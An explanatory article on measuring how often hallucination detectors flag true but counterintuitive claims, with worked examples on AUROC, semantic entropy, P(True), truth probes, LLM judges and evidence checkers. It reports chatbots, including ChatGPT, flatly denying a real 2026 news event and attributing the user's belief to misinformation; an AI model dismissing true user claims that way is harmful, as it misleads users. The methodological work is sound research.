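# Building test sets of true but counterintuitive claims for hallucination detectors

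## Why false alarms on surprising truths go unmeasured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent statements that are false or made up, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores how likely a model's statement is to be a hallucination, so that people can hide, correct or double-check the statements that score high. A detector can miss a false statement, and it can also flag a true one, which is a false alarm. False alarms are a particular worry with true claims that are counterintuitive, meaning that a given group of people expects them to be false or a given model rates them as probably false. Hardly anyone has counted false alarms on such claims, because the usual test questions ask for familiar facts.

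### A true event that ChatGPT denied

Fortune (2026) reported that early on January 3, 2026, the United States struck Venezuela and said it had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out. A little before 9 am Eastern time, WIRED asked four AI services why this had happened (*The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*). ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," said Maduro was still in power, and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise. Anthropic's Claude first answered that no such thing had happened as of January 2025, its knowledge cutoff (the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing). It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. Google's Gemini confirmed the attack straight away.

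Old training data explains only part of this. The Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5 and got a correct answer based on a web search. Two days is too short for retraining, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity told WIRED that its own system failed because it had classified the question as "likely fraud" and passed it to a weaker model.

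The error at issue here is treating a true claim as likely false because it does not fit what a system has learned, and that happened in this case. But none of this tested a hallucination detector. There was one question, with no scores and no false claims for comparison. Perplexity's "likely fraud" label comes closest to a detector's false alarm, though the company did not say what triggered it.

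### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector flags every claim that scores above a chosen threshold. A false positive, or false alarm, is a true claim that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of true claims it flags, and the detection rate, which many papers call "recall" or "true-positive rate", is the share of false claims it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every claim has a perfect detection rate.

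*HalluPeer* (2026) tested a detector, a fine-tuned version of the model Qwen3-32B, on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, 20 of which contained a hallucination. The unit is a whole review, but the arithmetic is the same as for single claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a hallucination | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Reviews without one | 252 | 889 | 1,141 |

The detection rate is 100% (20/20), and the false-positive rate is 22.1% (252/1,141). Because hallucinations were rare in these reviews, 252 of the 272 alarms were false. With only a prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or about three reviews.

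Lowering a detector's threshold catches more false claims but also flags more true ones. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) set the threshold so that a detector would flag at most 30% of correct answers. At that threshold, it caught 66% of the wrong answers on one set of quiz questions and 88% on another.

Instead of choosing a threshold, many papers report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen false claim higher than a randomly chosen true one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC makes detectors with different scoring scales easy to compare, but it pools all the true claims in the test, so a handful of unusual ones can barely change it.

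### How researchers build a standard benchmark

Test sets for hallucination detectors are usually built from questions with known answers, very often those in TriviaQA. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 96,000 question–answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The questions cover facts such as the common name for solid carbon dioxide (dry ice) and the country where the Battle of El Alamein took place (Egypt). In a sample of 200 answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles.

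To turn this into a test of detectors, researchers first have a language model answer the questions. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models Using Diversion Decoding* (2026) prints this sample question: where in England was the actor Nigel Hawthorne born? The reference answer is Coventry, which TriviaQA lists in thirteen accepted forms, from "Coventry, UK" to "Metropolitan Borough of Coventry". Researchers then label the model's answer, some by measuring how much its wording overlaps with the reference and others by having another language model compare the two. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and then dropped the abstentions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that some automatic labellers mark down a correct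 answer for adding a true detail that the reference lacks.

The detector then scores each answer without seeing the reference, and the researchers compute the AUROC from the scores and labels.

Both the true and the false claims in this procedure come from the answering model's responses to quiz questions. TriviaQA comes with no wrong answers, as *CHORD* (2026) notes in describing its own use of the data, so every false claim in the test is a mistake the model made. The true claims are the answers it got right, and nobody selects them for being surprising.

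Li and colleagues looked up the original test data for 17 hallucination detectors and variants, and nine of them included TriviaQA. Other researchers have long considered it outdated as a test of what models know. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a harder question set called SimpleQA, describes it as "too easy for today's language models", and *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as saturated. Detector papers still used it through 2026. An easy question set can still be useful for testing detectors if the model makes some mistakes, but there is a problem with which answers end up in the "true" group.

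### Where "true" and "expected" become nearly the same label

Quiz facts appear on many web pages, so a model trained on those pages gives the right answer a high probability. When the model has not learned a fact, it spreads probability over several plausible names and outputs one, often the wrong one. In a benchmark of quiz questions, then, the correct answers mostly have high probability and the hallucinations mostly have low probability. A detector that measures only how improbable an answer is will do well on it.

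Perplexity is close to being such a detector. It measures how unlikely the model found the wording of its own answer, without checking any facts. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.91 for perplexity on TriviaQA, but 0.62 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. When they asked the model to grade its own answer, the AUROC fell similarly, from 0.88 on TriviaQA to 0.55 on TruthfulQA.

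That is only suggestive, because the two question sets differ in wording and in the kind of answer they call for, as well as in how familiar the truth is. A lower AUROC could also mean that the detector flagged true answers that sounded wrong, or that it passed false answers that many people believe. Not every detector's score fell. SAPLMA, a classifier that uses a model's internal activations, scored 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.86 on TruthfulQA with the model Qwen3-8B, although Li and colleagues had trained it on labelled examples from each set before testing it there.

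*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) provides evidence on believable falsehoods, using questions about scientists that set a model's reasoning against its prior associations. Models often failed these questions even when they could state the relevant facts separately. Detectors without access to outside evidence scored between 0.53 and 0.66 on the resulting answers, while a method that could read the scientists' full profiles reached 0.99. The low scores are consistent with these detectors relying on what the model expects, but they don't measure how often a detector flags a surprising truth.

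Familiar facts may also inflate the detection rate. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), GPT-3.5 caught more false statements when the people and things involved had more Wikipedia page views. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple rules based on answer length matched or beat some elaborate detection methods on standard question sets, including TriviaQA. Both familiarity and length correlate with truth in these data, though neither makes a claim true.

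### A good score that hides the failure

Suppose a benchmark has 500 true and 500 false claims, and a detector responds only to how surprising a claim is. It flags 90% of surprising claims and 5% of expected ones, whether or not they are true.

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 480, of which 24 flagged | 60, of which 3 flagged |
| Surprising | 20, of which 18 flagged | 440, of which 396 flagged |
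| All | 500, of which 42 flagged (8.4%) | 500, of which 399 flagged (79.8%) |

The detector has no information about truth beyond surprise. Within either row, it flags true and false claims equally often, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5, and it flags 18 of the 20 surprising truths. Its overall results still look respectable, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 8%. If its only scores are "flag" and "no flag", its overall AUROC is (1 + detection rate − false-positive rate)/2, or 0.86.

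Readers would not notice false alarms on surprising truths from the overall AUROC. Removing all 20 surprising truths raises it only from 0.86 to 0.87. If 200 of the 500 true claims were surprising, the same detector's false-positive rate would jump to 39% and its AUROC would drop to 0.70. The result depends heavily on the proportion of surprising truths, which nobody sets on purpose in a benchmark made from quiz questions.

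Benchmark designers have mostly looked for other gaps. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) listed properties that a detector benchmark should have and found that no existing one had them all. The two largest gaps they named were a shortage of tests with long source documents and a lack of realistic errors in the labels, not a lack of surprising truths.

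These false alarms are also hard to measure in practice because a tester must establish that each claim is true, which is easiest for facts that reference works already cover. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. The sources neither supported nor refuted 30.5% of the claims in a random sample. Some of those claims may well be true, but a benchmark that needs a reference answer cannot include them.

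### What a filter throws away

Flagging surprising claims can be reasonable. In the invented example, 396 of the 414 surprising claims that the detector flags are false, so a reader who distrusts all of them will be right about 96% of the time. Someone who wants quick answers to ordinary questions may be willing to lose the other 18, which are true.

This is a bad trade-off for someone looking for new findings. Suppose a research group has a model draft claims from recent results and discards whatever the detector flags. In the example, 559 claims survive, and filtering raises the share that are true from 50% to 82%. The filter appears to work, but nearly all of that improvement is in claims about things the group already expected. Only two of the 20 surprising truths survive, along with 44 surprising falsehoods. A surprising claim that survives is therefore no more likely to be true than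 it was before filtering (about 4% in both cases), and the group has a tenth as many real surprises to find.

If the group never looks at the discarded claims, it can't tell whether any were true. Sending flagged claims to a person instead of deleting them should help if that person checks the evidence. Some people, like the detector, judge a claim by whether it seems plausible. When asked how they had recognised hallucinations, one respondent in the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) answered, "They contradicted common sense."

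## How each kind of detector judges a claim

Most hallucination detectors use one of five methods: they compare a model's repeated answers, read the probability it gives to the word "true", classify its internal activations, ask a language model for a verdict, or look the claim up. These methods can judge the same claim very differently. For example, the claim that Mercury is, averaged over time, the closest planet to Earth is true, but most people would say Venus, which comes nearer to Earth than any other planet but then spends long periods on the far side of the Sun.

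A tester also has to know whether a detector can score the claims in a test set. The tester supplies those claims, but some detectors only work on answers that a model wrote itself.

| Family | What the score reflects | Does it accept a supplied claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling methods, such as semantic entropy | Disagreement among a model's answers to one question | Only after the tester turns the claim into a question |
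| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "true" as a verdict | Yes, if the tester can see token probabilities |
| Truth probes | The model's internal activations | Yes, if the tester can see the activations |
| LLM judges without search | A model's written verdict | Yes |
| Evidence checkers | Agreement between the claim and documents | Yes, given a search engine or a document collection |

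### Disagreement among sampled answers

A model that has learned a fact tends to give the same answer every time, while a model that is guessing tends to give different ones. Semantic entropy turns this into a score. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out three steps: sample several answers to a question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

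The sum runs over the groups, and p(C) is the fraction of samples in group C. If all the answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If ten samples all differ in meaning, H reaches its maximum of log 10, which is about 2.30 with natural logarithms.

A second, smaller model groups the answers. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), two answers share a group only if this model gives a probability above 0.5 that each one follows from the other. "Venus" and "It's Venus" pass this test, but "Venus" and "a rocky planet" don't, because other planets are rocky too.

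Suppose three models each answer the question "Averaged over time, which planet is closest to Earth?" ten times.

| | Venus | Mercury | Mars | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Model A's answers are split, so a detector with a threshold below 0.90 flags all of them, including the three that correctly say Mercury. Model B always gives the popular wrong answer and Model C always gives the surprising right one, so both get the best possible score. A truth that surprises people therefore causes a false alarm only when the model's answers are split. Such splits seem likely when a wrong answer is better known than the right one, but this is a guess about models and doesn't follow from the formula.

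The formula doesn't include a claim either. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes high entropy for a question as a sign that the model is probably hallucinating when it answers. The paper also warns that small changes to a model can considerably shift the probabilities used to calculate the score, so its method adjusts the confidence assigned to the score.

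*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* adds another signal that might catch Model B: the perplexity of the answer, on a logarithmic scale. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens))

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had picked each token from four equally likely options. A model may repeat a wrong answer ten times and still give its wording a low probability. Perplexity would then expose an error that entropy misses. But it would also count against a true answer with a low probability, so adding perplexity could catch more falsehoods while raising more false alarms on surprising truths.

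### Turning a supplied claim into a question

A tester can apply a sampling method to a supplied claim by writing a question that asks for the surprising part without giving it away, as the question above does for the Mercury claim. The tester then samples answers and must decide how to use them.

Semantic entropy alone can't distinguish a true claim from its matched falsehood, a false claim built to resemble it, because both lead to the same question and so get the same score. For example, Model A's entropy is 0.90 whether the tester supplies the true answer, "Mercury", or the false one, "Venus".

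A better score is the share of sampled answers that disagree with the claim. This score does depend on the claim, but in this example it is higher for the true claim about Mercury than for the false one about Venus. With Model A, the Mercury claim scores 0.7 and the Venus claim 0.4. With Model B, they score 1 and 0, the widest possible gap. An agreement score like this will flag any true claim that the model would not have produced itself, so it is more prone to false alarms on surprising truths than semantic entropy is.

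A small change in a question's wording can change its correct answer. Averaged over time, the closest planet to Earth is Mercury, but the planet that comes closest is Venus, so a tester who leaves out "averaged over time" could wrongly mark down a good detector. To catch such mistakes, testers can have someone answer each question from the reference source and check that the answer matches the original claim. They can also write several questions for each claim and average the scores, because a model may answer correctly under one phrasing and incorrectly under another.

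Some claims don't fit an open question with a short answer. To test "sharks appeared before trees", a tester can ask which of the two came first. With only two possible answers, entropy cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, so these scores are not comparable with scores from open questions. Asking "Did sharks appear before trees?" is simpler, but it shows the model the claim and asks whether it is true, much as P(True) does.

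### The model's own true-or-false verdict

For P(True), the detector shows the model a statement, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies before the model writes anything. It then rescales them to add up to 1:

P(True) = p("true") / (p("true") + p("false"))

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.1 and "false" 0.4, P(True) is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and the claim's hallucination score is 0.8. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) begin the prompt with six solved examples, following the method's original design.

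P(True) is one way of measuring the model's credence in a claim, so a true claim that surprises the model gets a high hallucination score almost by definition. A tester who also used P(True) to grade how surprising the claims are would determine the result in advance.

Popular science writers like surprising facts such as the one about Mercury, so these may appear many times in a model's training data. P(True) can then be high for a claim that most readers would doubt. The method's false alarms should therefore concentrate on true claims that are unlikely given the training data, and a test set made only from human surveys could miss many of these claims.

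The reliability of a model's verdict also depends on the model. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2023 experiment on simple statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. With that experiment's older models, asking "Is it true that...?" and comparing probabilities gave 56% accuracy, barely better than chance. Haller and colleagues used the same statements with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and P(True) reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. The prompts and measures differ, but the improvement is large enough that old results for this family of detectors are a poor guide to how current models perform.

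### Truth probes

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, to predict whether a statement is true. To make one, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each through the model, record the activations at the end of the statement, and train the classifier to separate the two groups. They can then apply the probe to any new statement, including one supplied by a test set. They need access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

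Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a particularly simple probe. They averaged the activations of the true statements, averaged those of the false ones, and took the difference:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The probe's output for a new statement with activations x is σ(θ·x), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A statement whose activations point in the direction of θ gets a score near 1, meaning "true". SAPLMA, an earlier probe, uses a small neural network instead. When Servedio and colleagues trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, it averaged 83% accuracy with Llama 2-7b at the best layer. Accuracy ranged from 70% on chemical elements to 92% on cities.

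How a probe scores a surprising truth depends on what it learned in training. Servedio and colleagues point out that most of the false statements in SAPLMA's training data came from random substitution, which produced claims such as that hydrogen has an atomic number of 34 or that zebras get around by flying. A classifier that only recognised absurdity would do well on that data, and it would presumably flag true statements that sound absurd.

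Servedio and colleagues then built harder data by choosing false statements that had low perplexity under the model. They also dropped true statements to which the model assigned too little probability relative to the alternatives, in order to test only facts the model had learned. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the claims needed to test for false alarms.

#### When likely text is false

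If a model's activations reflect how likely a text is, a probe could learn to detect likelihood and be mistaken for a truth detector. Marks and Tegmark tested this in 2023 with LLaMA-2 models. Using 10,000 texts that made no factual claim, they trained probes to distinguish texts ending in the most likely next token from texts ending in the 100th most likely. They then tested these "likely text" probes on true and false statements.

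The probes did well on statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", where likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 in the largest model. Adding "not" to such statements reverses the correlation to −0.89. In a similar set about cities, for example, the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the statement false. On data where likely statements tend to be false, the "likely text" probes did worse than chance, so they tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones.

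Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better. For example, probes trained on statements comparing the size of two numbers were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations with the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models represent something about truth beyond how plausible a text is.

This is encouraging for truth probes, but it doesn't settle whether they track truth or common belief. "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is an unlikely string of words, yet nobody would find it surprising. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they could not separate truth from related properties such as "commonly believed". A true but counterintuitive claim has the first property but not the second. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) similarly say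 their own probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

#### When the wording becomes unfamiliar

Haller and colleagues tested whether probes still work when a familiar statement appears in unfamiliar form. They altered statements and question–answer pairs from four data sets with typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. All the changes except negation, which swaps true and false, preserved the meaning. They used each altered set's average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar it was. They checked this measure against word-sequence counts for a model whose training data is public, and the two agreed closely.

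Researchers tested P(True), a linear probe and a neural-network probe on ten models, training more than 2,000 probes. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the set of simple true and false statements, all three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. The standardised slope was −0.64 for P(True), −0.46 for the neural-network probe and −0.43 for the linear probe, where a more negative number means a steeper decline. AUROC also fell on the other data sets, including TruthfulQA.

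Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on altered statements, so a mismatch between training and test data does not explain the decline. Gaps in the model's knowledge do not fully explain it either. When they kept only exam questions that the model answered correctly, AUROC was higher but fell about as steeply. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the neural-network probe declined most sharply on the largest, which has 70 billion parameters, although P(True) declined slightly less as models grew.

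The experiment varied the surface form of statements, not how surprising their content was, so it doesn't show that probes fail on surprising truths. A misspelled "Paris is in France" has high perplexity even though everyone expects its content, and a counterintuitive claim such as "Mercury is the closest planet to Earth on average" can be written in ordinary English. One of the paper's results is also a reason not to extend the conclusion from wording to content. Probe performance held up well under the alterations on some topics that had relatively high perplexity from the start, such as electrical engineering, but declined sharply on better-represented topics such as US history.

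A fall in AUROC also doesn't show which kind of error increased. Wording in a test set should be equally natural in true and false claims and at every level of surprise. Otherwise, the effect of an awkward sentence could be mistaken for the effect of a surprising fact.

### LLM judges without search

An LLM judge is a language model given a claim and an instruction such as "Decide whether this claim is true or false." This works with any chatbot and any claim. A judge can reason at length before answering, whereas P(True) takes a probability before the model has written anything. A bare verdict leaves no threshold to adjust, so testers often ask for a rating from 0 to 100 or average several verdicts.

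A judge could be more or less likely than P(True) to accept a surprising true claim. Given time to reason, the model might compare the orbits of Mercury and Venus and work out the right answer, or it might produce a fluent argument for what it already expected. For an event after the model's knowledge cutoff, the judge can only assess whether the event sounds plausible.

Existing results show that judges can lean toward accepting claims or toward rejecting them. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* collected 4,800 verdicts from eight language models and measured their truth-bias, the tendency to call a statement true whether or not it is. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had less of this bias than other models but more than people. A judge with a strong truth-bias will raise few false alarms because it flags few claims at all.

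In a benchmark known as KaBLE, at least one reasoning model leaned the other way. Its makers took 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history, mathematics and medicine. Half were facts that they had verified with sources such as Britannica and NASA, and the other half were the same facts with a key detail changed. They tested 24 models, including older ones and reasoning models. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, gives these results for checking facts:

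| | Correct on true sentences | Correct on false sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | nearly 90% | under 50% |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Treated as a hallucination detector, o1 has a detection rate of 98.2% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. It is better than GPT-3.5 on both, but its errors now fall mainly on true sentences. If o1 judged each sentence once, it wrongly rejected about 28 of the 500 true ones and wrongly accepted about nine of the 500 false ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. Dolan suggests that efforts to reduce hallucinations may have overcorrected. That is plausible, but the comparison does not test it, and o1 is now an old model.

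The true sentences in KaBLE came from standard reference sources and were not chosen for being hard to believe. The 5.6% false-positive rate on these sentences therefore doesn't measure the rate for surprising truths, which is probably no lower.

#### Plausibility in place of logic

Tests of logical validity give more direct evidence that expectations can distort a model's verdict, because expectations should play no part in them. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They asked models to decide whether each conclusion followed from its premises, regardless of whether it was true. One valid example is "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats." The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises (given that canines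 exist).

The model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged the arguments with the following accuracy, first when it answered directly and then when it reasoned step by step.

| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |

When the model answered directly, it rejected 39% of the valid arguments with false conclusions and none of those with true conclusions. It also accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues average the accuracy gaps for valid and invalid arguments to get what they call the content effect, which is 0 if plausibility makes no difference. It was 0.35 for this model. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to about 0.10, and in a second model, Qwen3-14B, from 0.21 to 0.01.

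Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. They used differences of average activations, much as Marks and Tegmark did, to find one direction for "valid" and another for "plausible", and the two were similar. Adding the "plausible" direction to a model's activations could change whether it classified an argument as valid.

The result is only indirect evidence about surprising truths, because "plausible" in this experiment meant true in the real world. The unexpected conclusions were all false, so the model never had to accept a surprising fact. The result does show that a sense of what is plausible can affect a judgment about something else, and that reasoning reduces this effect. A tester should therefore run the same judge with and without reasoning and compare the false-positive rates. If reasoning mainly helps a judge set expectations aside, it should lower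 the false-positive rate most for surprising claims.

### Checkers that retrieve evidence

An evidence checker turns the claim into a search query, retrieves passages, and uses a model to check whether they support or contradict the claim. It can score supplied claims directly, and it is the only one of the five families that can use information the underlying model lacks.

The checker's verdict on a surprising truth depends largely on what its search returns. A checker with a good astronomy source should accept the Mercury claim. One that searches the open web may also find many pages that call Venus our nearest neighbour, and it may count them as contradicting the claim. The designers also have to decide how the checker responds when it finds no evidence for or against a claim. If it flags unsupported claims, it will flag recent findings and obscure facts, however plausible they sound.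 There can be many such claims, as Saeed and Razniewski found in their encyclopedia articles.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that performance depends heavily on the quality of retrieval. With web search, OpenAI's models improved moderately and often cited PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, or other credible sources. Google's models rarely found relevant sources. Performance rose dramatically when the researchers built a database of summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the models the most relevant ones along with each claim. But this works only for claims that a fact-checker has already examined, and these are unlikely to include a new and surprising finding.

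#### Scientist QA

The most direct comparison between evidence checkers and other detectors uses Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The paper pairs scientists with very similar Wikipedia-based profiles, uses a model to write a description that fits both, and adds one fact that rules out one of them. The answering model then has to choose which of the two named scientists fits the description. Without the profiles, DeepSeek V3.2 Chat got 37% of the questions wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got between 2% and 4% wrong, although Gemini may have had an advantage because an earlier Gemini model helped write the questions. With both profiles in the prompt, no model got more than 3.4% wrong.

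For the comparison of detectors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the questions and each detector scored the answers.

| Detector | Family | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampling | 0.528 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Sampling | 0.580 |
| SAPLMA | Truth probe | 0.657 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | Evidence | 0.809 |
| MiniCheck, contrasting the two scientists | Evidence | 0.987 |

The errors were often confident, as when Model B answered "Venus" ten times, so semantic entropy barely separated them from correct answers. It did no better (0.518) on questions where the model had separately got the relevant facts about both scientists right.

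MiniCheck scored 0.987 while reading the same profiles that the researchers had used to make the questions, so its score is not a fair measure of how much better evidence checkers are in general. A checker that has to search for its evidence will not always find a page with the answer.

Scientist QA also tests whether detectors catch errors, not whether they leave true claims unflagged, because it does not grade the correct answers by how surprising they are. The scientists' fame cannot replace such grades, because all the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. This suggests that the misleading associations were more specific than a preference for well-known names.

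### Which predictions have been tested

None of these experiments counted how many true claims a detector flagged in a set chosen for being surprising. The closest tests ran LLM judges on genuine news stories and truth probes on models that further training had led to accept false claims. The prediction that semantic entropy, P(True), perplexity and evidence checkers raise false alarms on surprising truths is so far based only on how these methods work.

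The predictions differ enough for a test set to tell them apart. A fact that surprises most people but appears all over the web should pass P(True), the sampling methods and evidence checkers. A result that was published last week and contradicts the textbooks should fail with every method that relies on what a model has already learned. It should pass an evidence checker only if the search finds the result and the checker gives it more weight than the textbooks.

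## Deciding which claims to compare

Before collecting claims, a tester has to decide whether they should be surprising to the public, surprising to specialists, or improbable under a language model. A claim can meet only one of these criteria.

| Who is surprised | Claim | Why the others are not |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Teaching at Oxford began before the Aztecs founded Tenochtitlan. | Historians know the dates (about 1096 and 1325), and trivia websites often repeat the comparison. |
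| Specialists | A solid can have an ordered atomic structure that never repeats. | This shocked crystallographers in the 1980s. Most people have no view on it, and current models' training data covers the Nobel Prize it earned in 2011. |
| A model | US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. | Anyone who followed the news knew, although ChatGPT denied it. |

Claims also become less surprising over time. Crystallographers now learn about these solids as students, so a test based on specialists' expectations needs recent findings, or predictions that specialists made before they saw the result. A model's predictions can also change with each new version. A label of "surprising" therefore needs to specify the group whose expectations were used and the date.

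Whose expectations the claims should contradict depends on what the tester wants to know. To measure how often a detector hides truths that would be news to its users, the tester should choose claims those users find unlikely. To find out why the detector fails, it is more useful to choose claims that the model behind it rates as unlikely, since most detectors rely on that model's ratings. The tester has to define the test set by one group's ratings, but can also collect ratings from the others and re-sort the claims later.

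### Counterintuitive, obscure and new claims

A detector may flag a true claim that nobody finds strange. Three kinds of claim are easy to confuse:

- **Counterintuitive:** the group expects the claim to be false, as most people would with the earlier claim about Mercury.
- **Obscure:** the group has little opinion either way. Few people know whether the actor Nigel Hawthorne was born in Coventry.
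- **New:** the claim became known after a model's knowledge cutoff. Spain's win in the 2024 men's European football championship is new to Llama 3.1, whose training data ends in 2023, but a Spanish win is nothing strange.

A claim is counterintuitive if the group clearly prefers a similar alternative, and obscure if the group finds the two about equally likely. A low credence alone doesn't show which kind a claim is. Someone who has never heard of Hawthorne might give Coventry a 2% chance because England has many towns, but would give Leicester about the same, so that claim is obscure. The Mercury claim is counterintuitive because most people strongly prefer one wrong answer, Venus.

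A claim can be counterintuitive to one group and obscure to another, but it can't be both to the same group. In 2025 Mark Brittenham and Susan Hermiller proved that untying two knots joined together can take fewer steps than untying the two separately, where a step means passing one strand through another. The result contradicted a decades-old conjecture. It is counterintuitive to many knot theorists and obscure to the public, and it was published after Llama 3.1 was trained.

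Obscure and counterintuitive truths need separate results because errors on them point to different faults. A detector that flags obscure truths treats a lack of knowledge as evidence of falsehood, while one that flags counterintuitive truths favors a mistaken belief over a fact. Obscure claims are a particular problem for truth probes, most of which can only answer "true" or "false". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that one such probe assigned high confidence to claims that were neither true nor false to the model.

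### Why the test needs four groups

If a test set contains only counterintuitive truths, a detector that flags nothing gets a false-positive rate of 0%, the best possible score.

A detector that flags nothing makes no mistakes on surprising truths, so the test also needs surprising falsehoods, which it would miss. If another detector flags 35% of the surprising truths, the tester needs a group of expected truths to tell whether it flags them because they are surprising or flags 35% of everything. The test also needs expected falsehoods. Without them, every expected claim is true, and a detector could pass anything familiar without making a mistake.

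The table shows how often four simple detectors would flag each group.

| Detector | Expected truths | Surprising truths | Expected falsehoods | Surprising falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flags whatever is surprising | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If the groups are equal in size, how surprising a claim is doesn't help predict whether it is true. The detector that flags surprising claims then has an AUROC of 0.5, compared with 0.86 for a similar detector in the earlier invented benchmark.

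Comparing the four groups also shows what kind of problem a detector has. Suppose it flags 8% of expected truths and 35% of surprising truths. If it also flags 60% of expected falsehoods and 85% of surprising falsehoods, the gap between falsehoods and truths is 52 points for expected claims and 50 points for surprising ones. The detector separates true from false about equally well in both cases but flags surprising claims more often, which a higher threshold for those claims might fix. If it flags only 60% of surprising falsehoods, the gap for surprising claims shrinks to 25 points, and the detector is worse at judging them.

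The four groups can also help settle whether truth probes track fact or common belief. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the two overlap. Only surprising truths and expected falsehoods can show which one a probe tracks, because belief and fact agree in the other two groups.

### Writing a matched falsehood

A matched falsehood should differ from its true claim in one detail that someone can check. Valjakka and colleagues used a similar rule in their instructions for labelling hallucinations. A false answer had to be wrong about something specific, such as a name, date or place, and a vague wrong answer did not count. The ReFact data set, used in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), applies the idea to longer texts. It pairs 1,001 answers from a science forum with false versions that change a sentence or a few key phrases, and people then checked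 the results.

The size of the error also matters, because larger errors can be easier to detect. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) made false answers by shifting the numbers in correct ones. For questions about the year of a historical event, the AUROC of one score based on a model's internal attention patterns rose from 0.61 for the smallest shifts to 0.75 for the largest. If surprising falsehoods contain larger errors than expected ones, the detector will seem better at judging surprising claims than it is.

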